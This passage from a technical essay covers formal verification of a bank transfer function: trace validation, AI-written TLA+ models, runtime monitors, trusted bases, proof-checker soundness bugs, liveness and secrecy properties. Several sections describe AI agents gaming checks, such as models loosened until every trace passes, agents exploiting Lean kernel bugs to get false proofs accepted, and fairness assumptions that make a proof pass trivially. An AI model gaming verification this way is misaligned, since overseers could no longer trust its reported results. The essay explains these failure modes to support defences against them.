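Programmers usually get such evidence through trace validation. They add logging to the real system, run it, and have TLC check whether the recorded events form a possible path through the model. If the log shows that the bank changed the balances and recorded the identifier in separate transactions, TLC rejects the trace because the model has no state in which only one of these has happened. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024) notes that a team can easily repeat the check whenever the code or the model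 changes.

Making the model and the log agree takes work. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) reports that engineers changed the main model 107 times when they applied the method to Microsoft's framework. The work uncovered a serious safety bug, which persuaded the team to invest more in the method.

Property-based testing is a simpler way to check conformance. Engineers on Amazon's S3 storage service wrote small reference models in Rust. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* describes how they ran random sequences of operations on both the models and the real code and compared the stored data. The bank could do the same with a model that keeps balances and identifiers in memory, as long as the sequences include retries.

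Asking an AI model to write the TLA+ doesn't remove the problem. The benchmark *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests AI-written TLA+ models of eleven real systems, from a simple lock to large distributed databases. It checks whether each TLA+ model has valid syntax, runs in TLC, conforms to the code, and satisfies a set of invariants. In spring 2026, SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* reported that leading language models scored near 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on the invariants.

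The benchmark's developers had noticed the gap when they asked Claude to model Etcd, a database that uses a protocol called Raft to keep several servers in agreement. The result passed the syntax check and ran in TLC, but it closely resembled the model in the original Raft paper and had little to do with Etcd's code.

An AI-written model of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, had two more specific errors. When ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader, each server keeps only the latest vote from every other server. The model kept the old votes as well, so it could reach states that the real system never does. It also refused messages from a later election round, whereas a real server updates its own round number and then processes the message. As a result, the model could not reach states that ZooKeeper enters in every election. The first kind of error leads to false alarms,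 and the second can hide real bugs because TLC never explores the states where they occur.

SIGOPS describes a more precise form of trace validation that cuts the log into single steps and checks each one separately. It gives a pass rate for every action, so a programmer can see which part of the model is wrong. It can't check code that never ran. In one test, a lock operation had no recorded steps, so there was no evidence for or against it.

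The low scores are for language models working without a specialised agent. The same research team's agent, *Specula*, reportedly gets full marks for conformance and invariants. Specula repairs its models until they pass trace validation, which the benchmark also uses, so its high conformance score is not surprising. Repairing models this way also risks cheating, because a model that allows any change to any variable would accept every trace. Specula therefore also runs the model checker, which would show such a model reaching states that break the invariants.

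Its record on real software is more convincing. Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems and reproduced each one in the actual code. The researchers reported 89 of them, of which developers had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. But reproducing a behaviour does not prove that it is unwanted. For example, standard Raft requires servers to store an entry on disk before they report it as committed, but MongoDB can be configured to report it sooner for speed. Specula had to use the project's history to determine that this was deliberate.

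### Runtime monitors

Tests and models can miss situations that come up in real use. Runtime monitors can catch some of these by checking events as they happen or logs afterwards. PObserve, a tool for the modelling language P, checks logs and can use the same specification in testing and in production.

For `transfer`, a monitor works best just before the database makes a transaction permanent, when it can check the old and new balances against the contract and cancel the transaction if they violate it. This check would have stopped the customer from gaining 30. The monitor can also enforce the clause about other accounts without reading every balance in the bank, since the database can list the records that the transaction changed.

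A monitor that reads logs an hour later can only report that something went wrong. By then the customer may have withdrawn the extra 30, or the money may have gone to another bank. For some requirements, such as not revealing another customer's balance, even an immediate report is too late because nobody can undo the disclosure.

Monitors are also limited by the data they receive. If the log contains no identifiers, a double payment looks the same as two genuine payments. If the contract is wrong, a monitor that blocks violations will block legitimate transfers, so a cautious team might have it only report violations at first.

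How much a monitor slows a program depends mainly on how much the monitor has to track. *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (2025) checked 73 specifications at once during the tests of 1,437 Python projects. With one of its monitoring algorithms, the tests took 34 times as long on average and 5,500 times as long in the worst case, which would be too slow for a payment service.

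Checking only a few important points is much faster. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) found that adding eight monitors increased the delay when an AI agent calls a tool by about 0.87 milliseconds. Those monitors did no actual checking, so real ones would take longer, but comparing a few balances should add little more. The bank wants most answers within 200 milliseconds, and 0.87 is less than half a percent of that.

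### What a pass and a failure establish

| Use | A pass establishes | A failure establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Property-based test | The property held on the inputs tried | The code breaks the property on a known input, unless the input or the property is wrong |
| Model checking | The property holds in every state explored, for the sizes and faults in the model | The model has a flaw, which may or may not be in the code |
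| Conformance check | The recorded runs are possible in the model | The code, the model or the logging is wrong |
| Runtime monitor | No violation among the events seen so far | A violation occurred in real use, unless the monitor or its specification is wrong |

The version of the bank's code that moves the money in one transaction and records the identifier in the next can pay twice if the system crashes between them. It will pass property-based tests unless the generator can cause a crash at that point. The design will pass TLC, because the model moves the money and records the identifier in a single step. A conformance check can reject the code after one ordinary transfer if the log records the two transactions separately. A monitor can block the second payment if it compares each payment's identifier with those of earlier payments. If it compares them only with the identifiers the bank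 has recorded, it will let the second payment through, because the crash prevented the bank from recording the first one.

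## What a passed proof depends on

The earlier proof of `transfer` would not have prevented that second payment either. It took for granted that both assignments finish once the function starts, so it established nothing about a crash halfway through. Every proof about code has a trusted base, which is everything that has to be right before the result also holds for the running program. For `transfer` it has eight parts:

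| Part | What has to be true | What could happen although the proof passed |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the language | Numbers behave in the program as they do in the logic | The logic has no largest number but the program stores cents in 32 bits, so a balance that grows past $21,474,836.47 turns negative |
| Translation | The function in the proof is the function that the bank runs | The translation drops the code for a failed write, and the proof covers a simpler function |
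| Proof checker | Every proof that it accepts is valid | It accepts a "proof" for a version that never checks for overdrafts |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code says | The compiled function adds n to an outdated copy of b's balance |
| Runtime library | It reserves as much memory as the program asks for | Other data overwrites the balances |
| Operating system | Data that it reports as saved is on the disk | After a power cut, a has paid and b has received nothing |
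| Hardware | Memory keeps its contents | One flipped bit turns a balance of 100 into 228 |
| Callers and environment | Callers meet the precondition, and nothing else changes the balances during the call | Two transfers both see 100 in the account and both pay out 100 |

The verifier reports the same success in all eight cases. The bank loses money whether a faulty checker accepts a false claim or a compiler bug changes the program that runs while leaving the proof valid.

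### The lean-zip case

In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. In a talk that March, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented the code as proved "For every possible input". Leo de Moura created Lean. The main theorem is a little narrower. For all data d smaller than one gibibyte (2³⁰ bytes) and every compression level,

decompress(compress(d, level)) = d.

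The theorem covers only files that lean-zip compressed, not damaged or malicious files from elsewhere. It would also hold if compression and decompression both returned their input unchanged, although lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format.

kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes a weekend of attacks on the library. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the Claude agent doing the testing would not give up because it knew about the proofs. Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, along with tools that detect memory errors while a program runs. It also wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known flaws in zlib. In 105,823,818 runs it found no memory errors in the verified code.

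It did find a buffer overflow, but in the Lean runtime. The runtime function that reserves memory for an array of n bytes asks for 24 + n, because it needs some space for its own records. A 64-bit number can't exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n has that value, the sum wraps around to

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) − 2⁶⁴ = 23.

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes, and the program may read far more data into that space. A 156-byte ZIP file with a false size in its header could trigger this. The flaw was in every version of Lean 4 up to that point, so it affected many programs besides lean-zip.

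The same kind of file exposed a second bug, in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP headers. This code had no proofs. It tried to allocate however much memory the header specified, and the program crashed when the computer ran out.

The clean result for the verified code is weaker evidence for the proofs than it looks. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, with or without proofs, and the unverified header code had no buffer overflow either. The tools that Claude used mainly detect crashes and memory errors, so the campaign did little to test whether decompression returns the right data. The case does clearly show that a valid proof gives no protection against faults in the software underneath the verified code. If the bank ran `transfer` in a Lean program that also opened customers' ZIP files, the overflow could corrupt balances even though the proof would still be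 valid.

### Bugs in three verified systems

lean-zip is a single case. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

- 11 in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk
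- 3 in the verification tools
- 2 in the specifications

The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that keep the servers in agreement, although they searched for more than eight months. Such protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and the same researchers found many protocol bugs in unverified systems. So the proofs seem to have prevented bugs in the parts of the systems they covered.

Several of the bugs would be serious in banking software. Verdi saved a new copy of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old copy before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. One bug in Chapar made it apply the same update again when it received a duplicate network message, which could overwrite newer data. In IronFleet, interrupting the verification framework at the wrong moment could make it pass an incorrect program.

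IronFleet's specification also left out the bank's third requirement, about retries. The code recognised repeated requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission, and they added a comment to the source code to make it clear.

These were research prototypes, and 16 bugs is a small sample. Fonseca and colleagues also excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier from their search, so the study can't show that those parts are safe. Still, they found no shim bugs in IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three. They also note that the faulty parts were typically only a few hundred lines long, a tiny fraction of the trusted base.

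That makes the faulty parts easy to test. The researchers built a toolkit called PK that runs the shim layer without the verified code while duplicating and reordering network messages, interrupting disk writes and returning false error messages. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One that it misses is a crash that happens when a server tries to catch up after falling more than 500,000 requests behind. The function that crashes comes from verified code, but the proof didn't cover how much memory the function needs.

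### Writing the assumptions down

The developers of seL4, a small operating system kernel with some of the most thorough proofs of any software, publish a list of what those proofs rely on. The main items in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* are:

- About 340 lines of ARM assembly code are correct, as are about 1,200 lines that start the kernel.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
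- No other device, such as a network card, writes directly to memory in a way that damages the kernel.
- For the proof of secrecy only, information can leak only through the channels in the model. The developers know that this is false, because the model leaves out timing.

The list is useful because each item is narrow enough to check, and because the last one specifies which proof it affects. In the list, the developers also acknowledge that the proof relies on certain conditions about how the kernel uses memory, and that readers have to trust that they found them all.

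A similar list for `transfer` might read:

- Every balance and amount fits in a 64-bit number of cents.
- The database saves all the changes in a transaction or none of them.
- Transactions that involve the same account have the same effect as if they ran one after another.
- No other program changes balances directly.
- The compiler, the runtime library, the operating system and the hardware work correctly.

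An engineer at the bank can check the first four. The third needs particular attention because many databases do not guarantee it by default. The last item is too vague to check. To reach seL4's standard, the bank would have to name the versions it uses and list the functions in them that `transfer` depends on.

### When the proof checker is wrong

seL4 also relies on its proof checker, but advises readers to worry about the other assumptions first. That was good advice when people wrote the proofs, because someone trying to prove a true statement will rarely stumble on a bug that lets a false one through. An AI agent that searches for anything the checker will accept is more likely to find one.

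On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, the claim that the sequence described earlier always reaches 1. He had produced it with AI help. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, accepted it, as did nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the Lean team's explanation. The kernel failed to check one part of a definition. nanoda did check that part, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug, and the proof passed both checkers. The team pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report.

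Lean's (2026) notes for version 4.33.1 describe later bugs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported one using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then found two ways to exploit it. nanoda rejected both resulting false proofs, but it accepted a false proof based on a different bug that the same release fixed. Openwall (2026) quotes de Moura's comment that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

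The usual defence is to run several independent checkers on the same proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains the reasoning in its account of a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis: a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. If two checkers wrongly accept a particular false proof with probabilities p and q, and their errors are independent, the chance that both accept it is

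p × q.

If p and q are both one in 1,000, their product is one in a million. But the formula doesn't apply if the agent keeps searching until a proof passes both checkers, or if the checkers share code. lean4lean, another checker, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied the design of that part.

Independent checking is still worth doing because an attacker would then need a bug in every checker. By late November 2026, Lean's public comparison of checkers covered 36 programs in languages from Rust to COBOL. The official kernel and nanoda both rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the comparison, while several of the others accepted at least one. The official kernel needed only about 34 minutes of computing time to check Lean's whole mathematical library, and the fastest checker needed about one minute.

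A second checker doesn't help if the proof relies on an unchecked assumption. Lean's `native_decide` command runs compiled code and accepts the answer as an axiom. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a function that extracts part of a text. For an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. These two results combine into a contradiction, that an empty text is not empty, from which any statement can be proved. The kernel was working correctly. A reviewer could have spotted the trick by having Lean list the proof's axioms, which included one from `native_decide`.

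### Taking the compiler out of the trusted base

The original seL4 proof (Klein, 2009) assumed that the compiler was correct. On the processors that the newer proofs support, an automatic tool now checks that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so compiler bugs no longer go unnoticed. Anthropic and Theorem verified compiled code directly in their work on open-source libraries, as did Google DeepMind with Signal.

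Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that this helps. A model of a processor is probably simpler than a model of a programming language, and one model can serve programs in many languages. But the trusted base remains large because the proof still relies on models of the machine and of how Linux runs a program. If the Linux model is wrong about when data reaches the disk, a proof about the compiled version of `transfer` is wrong in the same way as a proof about its source code. A proof about compiled code also covers only one build, so the bank would have to redo the proof whenever it recompiled.

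The alternative is to verify the compiler once and use it for many programs. CompCert, a C compiler, has a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program should. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* describes how John Regehr and his students tested C compilers with many randomly generated programs. They found many bugs in GCC and Clang, the most widely used C compilers, but few in CompCert and none in the part that the proof covers. CompCert still has a trusted base. Its developers used an unverified tool to convert it from Rocq to another language, OCaml, and nobody has verified the OCaml compiler either.

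Trusting a compiler was easier when new ones were rare. Decades of heavy use have exposed many of the bugs in popular compilers. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for less than $20,000. It can compile Linux, but it has not had decades of use and has no proof of correctness.

Neither approach helps if an AI writes the translation from the program into logic. The resulting model can differ from the code, as the ZooKeeper model did, and the proof won't reveal the difference. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, recommend a mechanical translator based on an exact definition of the programming language. Fixing one of the translator's rules corrects every translation that uses it, whereas fixing an AI's translation corrects only that one. They also suggest a test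 that takes little effort, which is to turn the model into a program and compare it with the original on generated inputs, much as the S3 engineers did with their reference models. For `transfer`, this would expose the 32-bit problem if some inputs included very large balances.

### Can a proof guarantee anything about a machine?

Every way of shrinking the trusted base leaves something in it. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification* (1988, reprinted 2001) that this is unavoidable, because no proof can guarantee what a physical computer will do.

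He argues that a rule such as Hoare's rule for assignments can describe either an abstract machine or a physical computer. If we define an abstract machine in which bal(a) := bal(a) − n always reduces the balance by n, the rule is true by definition, and anything that follows from it is certain. For the bank's actual computer, the same rule is a prediction that a piece of memory will hold a particular number after the processor runs an instruction. Only experience can support that prediction, so a proof's conclusions about the computer are no more certain than the prediction.

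Fetzer's article angered many computer scientists. Mark Ardis and nine others replied in 1989 with a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, which called the article unserious and said Fetzer was wrong to claim that the purpose of verification was to provide an absolute guarantee. Fetzer later protested that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. If so, the two sides disagreed less about proofs than about how much people had claimed verification could guarantee.

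A 2019 message on a system safety mailing list, titled *Fetzer*, tries to refute the argument. If a specification is just `true`, a one-step proof shows that any program meets it, including one running on real hardware. This shows that verification is not inherently impossible, but the proof works only because the specification places no requirements on the machine. If the specification requires account b to gain n, the proof again depends on the prediction about memory.

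seL4's developers accept much the same limit. Their page acknowledges that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and gives the example of a cosmic ray that changes the contents of memory. Fetzer was right that proof can't provide certainty about a physical machine, but tests can't either, and engineers rarely need it. What a proof provides is a conditional guarantee: if the assumptions A₁ to Aₖ all hold, the running program meets its specification. It follows that

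P(the program breaks its specification) ≤ P(A₁ fails) + … + P(Aₖ fails).

Suppose the bank's list has five items, and each has at most a one in 1,000 chance of failing within a year. The chance that `transfer` breaks its contract that year is then at most one in 200. This holds even if the failures are related, for example if a power cut causes two of them at once. The true figure may be lower, since many failures wouldn't affect a transfer.

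The bank can test most of these assumptions. It can cut the power to a test database during a transfer, or run thousands of transfers from the same account at once. If the database passes, the bank has reason to think that failure is unlikely. The same tests are useful for every verified function that uses the database, because all of them rely on the same assumptions about it.

The estimate covers only the assumptions on the list. Verdi's recovery code assumed that every entry in its log was complete, but the operating system doesn't guarantee this if a server crashes while writing. A crash could therefore leave a partial entry that made the server fail each time it tried to restart. If nobody had listed that assumption, the estimate would have been too low, and no one would have thought to test the assumption.

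## Properties that logic can state but tools check badly

Three of the bank's requirements can be stated in logic but are hard to check, even if every assumption on its list holds: every accepted transfer eventually settles, a response reveals nothing about another customer's balance, and 99% of requests get an answer within 200 milliseconds. None of these is a condition on the balances before and after one call, so the methods that worked for the contract don't apply directly.

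### What Rice's theorem rules out

Suppose a vendor offers the bank a tool that reads any program and always answers correctly whether it meets the contract for `transfer`. No such tool can exist. To see why, take any program Q that needs no input and build a function that does two things:

1. Run Q.
2. Carry out the transfer correctly.

The function meets the contract exactly when Q finishes, because the money never moves if Q runs forever. The vendor's tool could therefore tell whether any program Q ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program, because someone could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

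Rice (1953) generalised this result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. A property is behavioural if it depends only on a program's results, not on how the program is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem is that no procedure can decide a non-trivial behavioural property for all programs. Rice showed that the same problem arises even for programs that produce a result for every input, since the property can still concern infinitely many inputs.

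Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Rice expected "special methods for particular functions", and the earlier proof of `transfer` is an example. Dafny avoids the theorem's limit because it may fail to reach a verdict and can require the user to supply a loop invariant. TLC avoids it by checking finite models.

A machine can check any finished proof. In principle, it could list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one. If the program has a proof, this search will eventually find it, but if not, the search may never end. An AI prover is in effect a far more efficient version of the same search.

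Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a real computer, because its memory is finite. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, possible states, so checking them all is infeasible.

### "Eventually" needs a fair scheduler

Requirement 4 needs temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and F means "eventually". For each request r, the requirement is

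G(accepted(r) → F settled(r)).

At every point in a run, if the bank has accepted r, it settles r at that point or later. The overdraft rule, G(bal(x) ≥ 0), looks similar but behaves very differently.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines the difference between safety and liveness properties. It treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, with the final state repeated forever if the program stops.

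- In a safety property, every run that breaks the property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
- In a liveness property, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property.

The overdraft rule is a safety property because once a balance goes below zero, the rule has been broken, whatever happens later. Settlement is a liveness property. A transfer that has waited ten years might still settle tomorrow, so no log can prove a violation.

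Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. If the contract for `transfer` includes termination, the safety property is that the function never finishes with wrong balances, and the liveness property is that it finishes. People usually prove safety with an invariant, but for liveness they need a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

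Suppose accepted transfers wait in a queue, and the system has two actions. Accept adds a transfer to the queue, and Settle completes the one at the front. The code for both may be perfect, yet this run breaks requirement 4:

Accept, Accept, Accept, Accept, …

Nothing in the model forces the scheduler, the software that decides what runs next, ever to choose Settle. The bank therefore needs a fairness assumption. Weak fairness means that if an action stays possible from some point on, it eventually happens:

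F G possible(Settle) → G F happens(Settle).

With this assumption, we can prove that r eventually settles. Each Settle reduces k, the number of transfers ahead of r, by one, and new transfers join behind r. Settle stays possible as long as r is waiting, so k reaches zero and r settles. If the queue instead served the newest transfer first, fairness would not help, because new transfers could keep arriving and going ahead of r.

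Weak fairness is also not enough if Settle needs a lock on the account and other programs keep taking and releasing that lock. Settle then repeatedly becomes possible but never stays possible. The proof needs strong fairness, under which an action that is possible infinitely often also happens infinitely often, and few operating systems guarantee this. Reviewers should read fairness assumptions as carefully as preconditions, because an agent could make the proof pass by assuming that every accepted transfer eventually gets its turn, which is nearly the requirement itself.

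TLC checks liveness by looking for a loop in which r never settles, which takes more time and memory than checking an invariant. IronFleet proved liveness for real code, but such proofs are still rarer than proofs of safety.

The bank probably wants something stronger than requirement 4, since "eventually" allows any finite delay. "Every accepted transfer settles within two days" is a safety property, and a monitor can detect a violation as soon as the deadline passes. But proving it requires assuming that the scheduler is fast enough as well as fair.

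### Secrecy is a property of pairs of runs

Suppose some accounts have a cap of $10,000, and `transfer` refuses a payment that would push the recipient over it. A customer sends $30 to account b in two possible situations:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer knows and controls | a holds $100 and sends $30 to b | The same |
| Secret balance of b | $50 | $9,980 |
| Response | Accepted | Refused |

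Neither response contains a balance, and the function followed its rules in both runs. The leak appears only when someone compares the runs, because the customer did the same thing in each and got different responses. A customer with enough money could exploit this. Each well-chosen request halves the range of possible balances, so 14 requests would determine the balance to the dollar.

Requirement 5 therefore has to compare runs. Let in(π) be everything the customer knows or controls in run π, and out(π) everything the customer sees. The usual formal version, non-interference, is

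for all runs π and π′: if in(π) = in(π′), then out(π) = out(π′).

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) named the wider class this belongs to. An ordinary property P is a set of runs, and a system whose set of runs is T satisfies it if T ⊆ P, so a checker can examine each run separately. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of runs, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. Every information-flow policy they examined is a hyperproperty.

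Ordinary temporal logic can't express such policies because its formulas refer to one run at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduced HyperLTL, whose formulas can refer to several runs at once. Existing tools have needed similar extensions. Alloy, a language for modelling software designs, tests a temporal property on each run separately, so *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) added a way to quantify over runs.

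If the bank wants to keep the refusal message despite the leak, it can weaken the requirement so that outputs must match only when the inputs match and the payment would fit under the cap in both runs or in neither. But each request still reveals one permitted fact, and 14 requests are enough to work out the balance, so the bank would also have to limit the number of attempts.

### Running two copies of the program

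A verifier built for single runs can still check non-interference if someone gives it two copies of the code. Let C₁ and C₂ be copies of `transfer` that share no variables. The requirement becomes an ordinary Hoare triple:

{in₁ = in₂} C₁; C₂ {out₁ = out₂}

The solver now looks for one request and two possible balances of b that produce different responses. With the cap, it would find a pair such as $50 and $9,980. This construction, called self-composition, turns a requirement on pairs of runs into a safety property of a single larger program. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) describes the same method for circuits, which the tool MCHyper implements. *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* (Schneider) explains how the method lets existing TLA tools check secrecy in system designs.

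Using two copies can greatly increase the number of states to check. If a model has a million states, two copies have up to a trillion pairs of states. Loops are also difficult because, if C₁ finishes its loop before C₂ starts, the verifier needs an invariant that describes exactly what the loop computes. If the copies take turns, one iteration each, it may be enough to show that their public variables are equal after each pair of iterations. *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (2025) identifies choosing a good interleaving as one of the main challenges of this approach.

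Tests can use the same idea with little computation. A property-based test makes each request twice, with the same public inputs and different secret balances, and compares the responses. A monitor can't choose the inputs, so it has to store earlier runs and compare each new one with them. A million requests make about 500 billion pairs. Finkbeiner describes ways to reduce the work, but even an efficient monitor can't detect a leak until two comparable requests happen to occur.

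### When another run has to exist

Suppose each response includes a random reference number. Two runs with equal inputs now have different outputs, so the two-copy check fails even though nothing leaks. If the random bits come from one place in the code, the bank can treat them as another public input and give both copies the same bits. This doesn't work if the variation comes from something the program doesn't control, such as the order in which requests arrive.

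Generalised non-interference allows for such variation:

for all runs π and π′, there exists a run π″ with the secrets of π and the public inputs and outputs of π′.

The property requires that anything a customer sees could also have happened with any other secret. A pair of runs is no longer enough to show a violation, because someone must also show that, for some other secret, no run of the system looks the same to the customer. Proving the property takes a method for constructing a matching run in every case.

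*Visualizing Game-Based Certificates for Hyperproperty Verification* (2025) treats checking a hyperproperty, which relates several runs of a system, as a game. One player moves through the system step by step, and the other answers with moves in a second copy, trying to keep the outputs the same. A winning strategy for the second player proves the property. But the second player may lose even though the property holds, because the right move can depend on what the first player does later. Finkbeiner describes a remedy, prophecy variables, which give the second player information about those later moves.

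The two-run version also has much lower theoretical complexity. According to Finkbeiner, checking a finite model against it is in NL, a class of problems that computers solve efficiently. Checking generalised non-interference is in PSPACE, where known methods can take time exponential in the size of the model. Each further switch between "for every" and "there exists" adds another exponential.

A system can also pass the harder check and still leak. For example, a response might include the last digit of b's balance 99% of the time and a random digit otherwise. Generalised non-interference holds because any digit can appear in the response whatever the balance is, but if the customer takes the digit shown as the real one, they will almost always be right.

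A bank can prove that a design keeps a secret, and an agent can then write code that follows the design but leaks the secret. Code is a refinement of a design if the design allows everything the code does. Refinement preserves ordinary properties but not all hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, but a refinement that always outputs the secret bit leaks it. Similarly, if the bank's design allows any eight-digit reference number, the agent's code could compute the number from b's balance and still follow the design.

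The two-run version doesn't have this problem, since removing runs from a system can't create a new pair that disagrees. The bank has reason to choose the stricter requirement where it can, because tools check it more easily and the result carries over from design to code.

### How a compiler can break secrecy

A program's response time is also an output. Suppose a customer confirms each transfer with a secret six-digit code, and the program compares the digits in order and stops at the first mismatch. A guess with a correct first digit takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure the difference needs at most 60 guesses, ten for each digit, instead of a million.

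Constant-time code avoids this. For a secret code x and a guess y, a programmer can write:

1. d := 0
2. For each i from 1 to 6, d := d OR (x(i) XOR y(i))
3. Accept the guess if d = 0

XOR gives 0 when two digits are equal, and OR preserves any difference found so far. The loop always runs six times. Constant time is formally a kind of non-interference in which the outputs also include every branch the program takes, every memory address it uses, and the operands of instructions whose speed depends on them. A tool can therefore check it using two copies of the program.

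But the compiler may recognize what the loop computes and replace it with a faster one that stops early. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) calls this kind of comparison a recurring example of the problem. The compiled program still accepts and rejects the same codes, so the compiler hasn't violated the C standard. Even a compiler proven to preserve results could do this, unless the proof also covered timing.

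In practice, compilers can undo constant-time coding. *Breaking Bad* (2024) found that GCC and LLVM replaced bitmask arithmetic with branches, added shortcuts that skip calculations, and split complicated conditions into several branches. Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM* (2025) reports that the study ran 44,604 experiments on eight cryptographic libraries, including HACL* and Fiat-Crypto, which have machine-checked proofs.

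Small changes to source code can bring a leak back. *Breaking Bad* applied random, innocent-looking edits to code that had compiled safely, and the compilers again produced operations that depended on secrets. Coding agents make many such edits. Kyber and HQC, two candidates in a US government competition for post-quantum encryption, had exploitable leaks because compilers turned division by a constant into an instruction whose running time depended on the secret.

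Most programming languages give programmers no way to state that code must run in constant time, as Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* points out. Developers have instead relied on assembly code, tricks that hide the code's purpose from the compiler, and turning off optimisation. Trail of Bits has written an LLVM extension, `__builtin_ct_select`, that chooses between two values without a branch. It was still under review in December 2025, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025).

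A more direct defence is to check the compiled program. *FreeSBee* (2026) notes that checks on source code are useful only under strong assumptions about the compiler. Its evaluation compares the shortest and longest possible running times of the binary, which a static analyser calculates from a model of the processor. It also measures real runs and tests statistically whether any remaining variation depends on the secret.

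Proofs can also extend to compiled code. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs* gives Coq proofs for both programs and compilers, and for compiled RISC-V code the only trusted parts are Coq (now called Rocq) and a model of what each instruction leaks. But if a real processor leaks something the model omits, such as how long a particular multiplication takes, the proof still passes. seL4's developers accept a similar gap, since their proof of secrecy leaves out timing altogether.

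### Response times, energy and probability

Requirement 6 is ambiguous until the bank decides which requests to count. Clarkson and Schneider distinguish a limit on the average response time within each run from a limit on the average over all runs. Only the second is a hyperproperty, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. A percentage limit also depends on the period over which it is measured. An hour-long outage that delays 0.5% of a month's requests is within the bank's 1% limit, even though nobody could make a payment during that hour.

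The simplest evidence comes from measurement. Suppose 9,920 of 10,000 test requests get an answer in time. If the requests are independent and typical, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 99.0% to 99.4%, just enough to support a 99% requirement. With 992 out of 1,000, the interval starts below 98.7%. Neither interval applies to a busier day than the one the bank tested.

PRISM and Storm are probabilistic model checkers. They take a model in which every step has a probability and can check statements such as

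P≥0.99 [ F≤200 answered ],

which means that the probability of an answer within 200 milliseconds is at least 99%. Suppose `transfer` can try the database three times before the deadline, and each attempt fails with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the chance of an answer is

1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%.

Now suppose the database is overloaded 5% of the time, and each attempt then fails with probability 0.7. The chance becomes

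0.95 × 0.999 + 0.05 × (1 − 0.7³) ≈ 98.2%,

and the requirement fails. Both tools can do such calculations for models with millions of states, far beyond what anyone could do by hand. But they work from a model, not from the bank's code, and they can't discover that the database is sometimes overloaded. Someone has to measure the failure rates and notice that failures come in groups.

Worst-case timing analysis starts from the compiled code. It uses limits on loop iterations and a detailed model of the processor to calculate an upper limit on how long any path through the program can take. Engineers use it for control software in aircraft and cars, which runs on fairly predictable hardware.

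Worst-case timing analysis works poorly for a payment service. Suppose reading a number takes 4 processor cycles if the number is in the cache and 200 if it isn't. If the analysis can't show which case applies, it must assume 200, so a thousand reads are counted as 200,000 cycles instead of 4,000. Other programs also compete for the processor, and network delay has no useful upper limit. A hard limit would also be stricter than necessary, because the bank asked for the limit to be met only 99% of the time.

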